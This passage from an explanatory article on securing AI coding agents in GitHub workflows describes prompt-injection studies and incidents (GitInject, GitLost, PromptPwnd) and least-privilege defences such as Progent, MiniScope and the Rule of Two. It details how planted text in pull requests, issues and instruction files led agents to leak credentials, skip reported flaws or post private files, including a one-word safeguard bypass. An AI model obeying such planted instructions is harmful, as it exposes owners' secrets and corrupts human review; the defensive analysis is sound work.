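2. It opens a pull request or issue that contains planted instructions.
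3. It lets GitHub run the workflow as usual.
4. It checks through GitHub's API whether the attack succeeded, and deletes the repository.

If the aim was to corrupt a code review, a language model judged the result and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

The study covered agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline in five workflows. The researchers tried eleven attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and ran each combination five times per model. Fifteen combinations succeeded with at least one model, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

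| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make the agent overlook a flaw in the code | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 | 4 |

Only the first two kinds can lead to a write. What an attacker can change depends on what the stolen credential permits and whether the agent's review counts as an approval.

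The most effective attacks used instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. An outsider added one to a pull request, and the workflow loaded it as the project's own guidance before the agent reviewed anything. In one test, Claude reported a security flaw in a pull request that had no instruction file, but didn't report it when the pull request included one with instructions to ignore that kind of flaw.

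Seven of the nine models followed both attacks that planted text in instruction files. When the planted text was in a pull request or issue description, six of the nine resisted every attempt to steal data or corrupt a review. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instruction-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, followed both. All three companies have released newer models since, so the results are better evidence about the workflows than about current models.

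Anthropic has also changed Claude Code Action. According to OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), version 1.0.74 restores the `.claude` folder and the `.mcp.json` file from the pull request's target branch, so an outsider's versions of those files no longer take effect. GitInject's attacks on Claude used a different file, `CLAUDE.md`.

Simulations also missed attacks that worked in live tests. The researchers compared 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo, an established simulated test for agents, missed 10 of those 14, and two other simulators missed all of them. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository saves the job token in a file on the runner, and the simulators had no such file for an agent to leak.

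Simulations can also predict a route that doesn't exist. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest attacks, and one of its suggestions was to plant instructions in a failed test's error messages. An agent that repairs failed builds would read them and move a release tag to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because GitHub omits a piece of information about outside pull requests that the workflow needs. On a privilege map, the edge would start from people who can push to the repository, not from outsiders. Ana should run her own tests from the kind of account she is worried about.

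Restricting what the agents could do gave only partial protection. After the agents lost the ability to merge, all nine attacks that arrived by pull request still achieved their original aims, because the agents still leaked credentials or wrote misleading reviews. A setting that stops the download step from saving the job token reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to six, and the agents could still do all their normal review tasks.

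The study has several limits. It covers only workflows that run without a maintainer's approval, although GitHub can require approval before an outsider's pull request starts a job. For Google's agent, the researchers changed the trigger to one that gives secrets to jobs started by outsiders, an option Google documents but warns about. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

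However, the workflows are common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mentioned Google's.

Isbarov and colleagues cite two earlier reports that found the same pattern at several vendors. *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman of Aikido Security, described in December 2025 how text in issues and pull requests could take over agents in GitHub workflows. It appeared 17 days before Cline added its triage workflow, and Khan says it covered exactly the misconfiguration that Cline then introduced. *Comment and Control*, by Guan, showed in April 2026 that similar text could let attackers steal credentials from Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent.

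Microsoft has seen attackers try to manipulate agents from several vendors in public repositories. In one case, an issue led a bot to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change in a pull request. The person who wrote the issue had no write access, but the bot could search and read files and open pull requests. Microsoft believes the person was testing the attack on a copy of a well-known project before trying it elsewhere.

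### Would a list of tokens have shown the missing links?

The table shows which of the overlooked links would have appeared on a complete list of each organisation's stored tokens and job tokens, with their permissions.

| Case | Overlooked link | Would the list have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | The triage job and the nightly release job shared a cache | No. The job token's listed permissions didn't mention the cache |
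| Cline | The nightly tokens could publish production releases | Yes, if the list recorded everything each token could publish |
| Cline | The exposed npm token still worked after the clean-up | Only if staff had tested the token, because npm's organisation page omitted it |
| Claude Code Action | A job with read access could get a token that writes code | No. That token didn't exist until the job requested it |
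| Claude Code Action | Any GitHub App could pass the check for write access | No. The mistake was in the action's code |
| Claude Code Action | One job could edit the issues that another agent obeyed | Partly. It would have shown the permission to edit issues, but not who read them |
| GitHub to AWS | A GitHub service account could run a job that used a cloud role | No. The link was in the role's trust conditions |
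| GitHub to AWS | The cloud role could create an administrator | No. It would have appeared in a list of cloud roles and their permissions |
| GitInject | An unmerged pull request could supply the agent's instructions | No. The link depended on which files the agent loaded |

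## How can write access be reduced without stopping the work?

After Ana removed the shared cache and narrowed her agent's token, her map still showed one route to production, through the coding agent and the review bot together. She could close that route by removing the coding agent's write access, but then the agent couldn't fix bugs.

Some measures disrupt the work less than that. It makes sense to start with those that remove whole branches of the privilege map, before those that only make a path harder to use.

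### Unused credentials

When Ana revokes a credential, every path that starts from it disappears. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. Most other measures depend on some check working correctly.

Ana starts with the credentials that have no identified purpose in her inventory, then looks at those nobody has used for months. Revoking them risks little disruption, because at worst a rarely used job fails and somebody has to create a new token for it.

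Her SSH key is harder to remove because she uses it herself, though the agent doesn't need it. She can run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and leave the key outside. But many coding agents rely on full access to the machine and break in a simple container, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which documents Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents inside workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a compromise in which the agent can read the machine's files, including its compilers, but can't change most of them, and empty folders hide locations that somebody has to choose.

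### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

Ana's new fine-grained token works only in the Tidetable repository and has no administrator rights. When a bug turns out to be in the infrastructure repository, the agent will be unable to fix it, and Ana will have to extend the token or fix the bug herself. If that happens every week, she may go back to the classic token.

A GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after one hour and work only for named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* that GitHub made apps easier to adopt in October by adding narrower permissions, relaxing a restriction on repository administrators who want to install apps, and simplifying the move to expiring tokens.

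Giving a token a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, but does little to prevent an agent's mistakes while the token is valid. The agent at PocketOS made its mistake in nine seconds. Tasks that last longer than an hour also need a fresh token, so the privilege map should include the program that issues it.

### Separate identities

Ana's agent opens pull requests from her account. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so Ben has to review all of the agent's work. If the agent had its own identity as a GitHub App, either of them could review its work. This would also stop the agent from approving Ben's pull requests as Ana. While it can do that, a rule requiring Ana's approval doesn't guarantee that she has seen the changes.

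In exchange, Ana has to set up the app, keep her own record of who gave the agent each task, and protect the app's private key, which can be used to issue new tokens.

### Proposing a change and applying it

An agent can do much of its work without permission to apply the result. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses this to divide a workflow into several jobs. Suppose Ben moves his triage agent to this system and also lets it propose small corrections:

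1. Ben describes the task in a text file and lists the writes he will allow, such as adding a label or opening one pull request. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow. In strict mode, it rejects a file that gives the agent's own job write permission.
2. When an issue arrives, the workflow cleans its text, for example by removing links to untrusted sites, and starts the agent in a container. The agent can read from GitHub but not write to it. The keys for the model and the tool servers stay in other containers.
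3. When the agent wants to change something, it calls a tool that saves the request. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
4. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the type and number of requests and remove secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent, which has no write permission, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and returns a pass or a fail.
5. If the requests pass, a separate job carries them out. To add a label, it needs write permission for issues. To open a pull request, it needs write permission for code and pull requests.

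An attacker who takes complete control of the first agent therefore can't change the repository directly. The fixed rules behave the same way every time. The second agent is a weaker safeguard because it is also a language model, reads material the first agent produced, and by default runs on the same AI engine.

The work suffers because the agent never sees what happens to its requests. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent gets back an identifier that confirms only that the system recorded the request. The agent has stopped by the time the pull request exists, so it takes another run to repair a failure in the project's tests. An agent can make one request depend on another, but GitHub doesn't undo the first if the second fails.

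### The job with write permission belongs on the map

The agent still chooses what the last job writes, within the limits Ben has set. Some of the available outputs go well beyond a proposal:

| Output | What the agent can cause | State it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `create-pull-request` | A new proposed change | Code, on a side branch |
| `push-to-pull-request-branch` | An edit to an existing proposal | Code, on a side branch |
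| `merge-pull-request` (experimental) | A merge, if the configured conditions hold | Code, including `main` |
| `create-check-run` | A result among a pull request's checks | Code, if a rule accepts it as a passed test |
| `approve-workflow-run` | The start of a run that was waiting for approval | Whatever that run can change |
| `dispatch-workflow` | The start of other workflows in the repository | Deployments, if one of them releases software |

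If Ben allowed both `create-pull-request` and `merge-pull-request`, the triage agent could propose a change and have it merged, even though its own job is read-only. GitHub warns that whether anyone reviews the change depends on the configuration and the repository's rules. Ana therefore draws an edge from the agent to the job that writes, and edges from that job to everything the configured outputs can change.

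She also has to look for settings that give the job more access, such as an output that uses a custom token or writes to another repository. If the file lists no outputs, GitHub enables one by default, so the agent can still open an issue.

### Protections the agent cannot edit

Tidetable's review rule is the last obstacle on the route through the coding agent and the review bot. The rule has to require a human reviewer, and no agent should be able to change it.

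Ana gives no agent the Administration permission. She names herself and Ben as code owners and requires a code owner's approval, so the bot's approval is no longer enough. The owned files include the program, the build scripts, the workflow files, the agents' settings and `CODEOWNERS`, since an agent could otherwise propose a change to its own limits and have the bot approve it. She also protects the production environment by requiring approval from her or Ben, and allows only jobs in that environment to use the cloud role.

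These rules don't help if an agent can use an administrator's login. Ana keeps her administrator rights on a separate account and never signs in to it on the laptop where her agent runs. As a result, changing a rule in an emergency takes her a few minutes longer.

The larger drawback is that changes have to wait for review. If the agents open 20 pull requests a day, two maintainers have to read all of them, and the maintainers may start approving them without looking. Ana can reduce the load by not assigning a code owner to files that never reach the website or the package, such as meeting notes. The bot can then approve changes to those files.

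### GitLost

All these measures limit writing, but an agent with read access can also do harm. In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue. It could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and it could post comments. The attack worked as follows:

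1. Levi opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a routine request from a sales executive.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent.
3. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and read a file in a private repository.
4. It posted the contents as a public comment.

GitHub's safeguards were supposed to prevent this, but Levi got past them by adding the word "Additionally" to the instructions. The repositories were Noma's own, so no company lost data.

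GitLost was a problem with read access. The agent changed no code, policy or deployment, and its only write was a comment, which the workflow allowed. However, if the private file had contained a working key that the filters didn't recognise, anyone who saw the comment could have used the key to gain write access.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) quotes no direct reply from GitHub but summarises its published guidance, which is to grant few permissions, keep secrets away from the agent and send writes through separate jobs. GitHub's documentation also states that dividing a workflow into stages doesn't protect against wrongly allocated permissions. By that standard, GitLost is a configuration mistake. Levi, however, calls it a critical vulnerability in the product, and according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers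 say a code change can't fix it.

The safeguard failed, as Levi says, and a model is a poor last check if one extra word can change what it does. But the agent could leak private data only because it also had access to private repositories. A job's own token works only in its own repository, so somebody presumably gave the workflow a broader credential.

GitHub has also worked on a check that doesn't rely on the model's judgment. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes labels for how secret and how trusted a resource is. An agent that carries a private repository's secrecy label can't write to a resource without that label, such as a public issue. A workflow can also set a minimum trust level for what the agent reads. A high minimum suits an agent that works only on maintainers' requests, but it would block the strangers' issues that a triage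 agent needs to read.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Noma's workflow combined three properties that are much less dangerous apart. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of them in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive data or systems;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Parkinson and colleagues add that these properties have to persist throughout a session. Suppose an agent reads a private file and then loses access to the repository. The text is still in its context, so the agent should not get permission to post publicly until somebody discards that context.

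The rule blocks some legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read strangers' issues can't move code from a private repository to a public one. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent still needs the same three properties. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the material and hand it to a separate session.

The rule is also too weak on its own for write access. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a public repository doesn't count as sensitive, so an agent that reads a stranger's issue and then pushes code to that repository has only two of the properties, and the rule allows it. Tidetable would still need its review requirement to keep the stranger's change out of `main`.

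### Permission limits for each task

Even a narrow token usually covers more than one task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope in OAuth, the framework behind many access tokens, permits a kind of operation without fixing its details. Ana's agent needs to change one function to fix the summer tide bug, but the Contents (write) permission lets it change almost any file in the repository. Several research systems try to narrow this access by checking each tool call against limits set for the current task.

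Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that uses rules about tools and their inputs. For the tide bug, a rule might allow the agent to push files only to Tidetable and only to a branch called `fix-summer-time`. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first set of rules.
2. An ordinary program checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
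3. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones didn't. If not, they take effect automatically. If so, they need approval.

A planted instruction may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission without triggering the approval step. In one test, only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

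Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other settings. The agent and the rule writer both used GPT-4o, now an old model. In the main tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates reflect how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

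*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and a model that writes them relies on its prompt for protection. The paper recommends having a separate model evaluate each update to the rules. The solver already prevents updates from silently expanding permissions, but it can't detect whether the first set of rules was too broad.

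For Ana, the shell is a bigger problem. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers, but in that mode it can't check tools built into the agent. A developer can cover those too by adding Progent to the agent's own code. Even then, a rule for a shell tool has to evaluate whole commands, which is much harder than checking a branch name.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, choose among a service's existing scopes instead of writing new rules. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it:

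minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), with at least one suitable scope for each call

Here x(s) is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(s) is the number of operations the scope allows. Suppose a plan has two calls. Each call has its own scope that allows three operations, and one shared scope covers both calls and allows four operations in total. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total of 3 + 3 = 6, while the shared scope gives 4. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, an agent can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way.

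MiniScope then prompts the user to refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the granted scopes cover. An agent can still misuse a scope it already has.

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because a scope with one operation that deletes a repository would score lower than a scope with ten that only read. Zhu and colleagues allow other scoring formulas, and a reviewer concerned with writes would need one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique. Two sets might have the same score but permit different things, in which case "least privilege" doesn't determine which one the agent should get.

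*Beyond OAuth* presents a third system, PAuth, which authorises the specific operations that a user's request implies. The table compares the results:

| System | Test setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many as without Progent |
| Progent | ASB | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About as many as without Progent |
| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real services, such as Gmail and Slack | Not measured | Not measured |
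| PAuth | AgentDojo and OpenClaw, an open-source agent | None | No legitimate task blocked |

None of the test settings described for these systems involves merging code or releasing software. While office requests tend to name their targets, as in "send this file to Alice", a request to fix a failing build doesn't specify which files the agent will have to change, so PAuth's perfect score may not carry over to software work.

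Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope added 1–6% to request time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. They also checked the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude request when users connect other services, and found six cases where these were excessive. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface presented the connection as read-only.

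### Elastic least privilege

Progent and MiniScope decide whether an agent may have a permission. Parkinson and colleagues (October 2026) propose also charging the agent for every minute it keeps one. Their example is a coding agent whose user works with two public repositories and 48 private ones:

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent can always do | Read issues in the two public repositories |
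| Envelope | The most it can get unless the owner changes the policy | Read and write code in all 50 repositories, and open pull requests |
| Ceiling | Operations and combinations that it can never have | Deletion, administrative changes, and all three Rule of Two properties together |
| Lease | How long it can keep an extra permission | Up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing |
| Budget | Units that pay for extra permissions | Up to 600 units, refilled at 5 per minute |

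The price per minute is the total weight of the extra permissions, multiplied by a factor that rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. If the session has a fraction φ of the properties in that combination, the factor is 1/(1 − φ). For the Rule of Two, which has three properties, the factor is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. A third would make the factor infinite, so the system refuses the permissions.

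In the example, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent has read strangers' issues, so the session starts with one property:

1. The agent requests permission to read the code, which costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. It takes 6 minutes to find the fault and spends 9 units.
2. It requests write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so the two permissions together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. A surcharge for repeated requests raises this to about 14.
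3. It makes the repair in 6 minutes, spends 84 units and gives both permissions back.

The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. An agent that requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would total 20 × 12 = 240 units, or 147 more. Most of that difference comes from giving the permissions back early. If the second agent also gave them back after 12 minutes, it would total 144 units, so requesting write access later saves only 51 of the 147 units.

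In a second example, a planted instruction leads the agent to collect private code and try to publish it. The ceiling blocks the publication. The budget also runs out, but by then the agent has had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. Copying a repository can take seconds, so the budget limits exposure much more than harm. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that permissions whose misuse can't be undone be placed in the ceiling or require approval for each use.

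The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has tested the system. The figures come from arithmetic and a short simulation in which the agent responds to prices as intended. Real models may ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. The closest evidence is an experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, in which privilege labels helped only partly and there was no budget that could run out. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work.

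### Fixed permissions or permissions that grow?

Ben's triage agent does the same thing every day, so he can give it a short, fixed list of permissions. It never has to request more permissions, and Ana's map of its access stays correct until somebody changes the settings. A general coding agent's tasks vary too much for a list like that.

Tests by Shi and colleagues offer some evidence for letting permissions change during a task. Agents completed more tasks, and fewer attacks succeeded, when the rules could expand than when they stayed fixed after the first step. Updates can also narrow the rules once the agent knows what it needs, which may explain why fewer attacks succeeded. Without human review, attacks succeeded least often when every narrowing was applied and every expansion was refused.

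Expanding an agent's permissions on request works only as well as people review the requests. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March figures, and a system that prompts about as often as MiniScope did for its cautious users could strengthen the habit of accepting. Permissions also have to be reduced again, and the scopes in MCP's authorization rules don't do this automatically.

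She can reasonably decide which extra permissions the agent may get by how easily she could undo a mistake. Her coding agent could start with read access and automatically get write access to a side branch for each task, because she can delete a bad branch. Access to another repository could require her approval and expire the same day. The agent should not be able to request permission to change the review rule or delete production data, and Ana or Ben can do those few jobs themselves.
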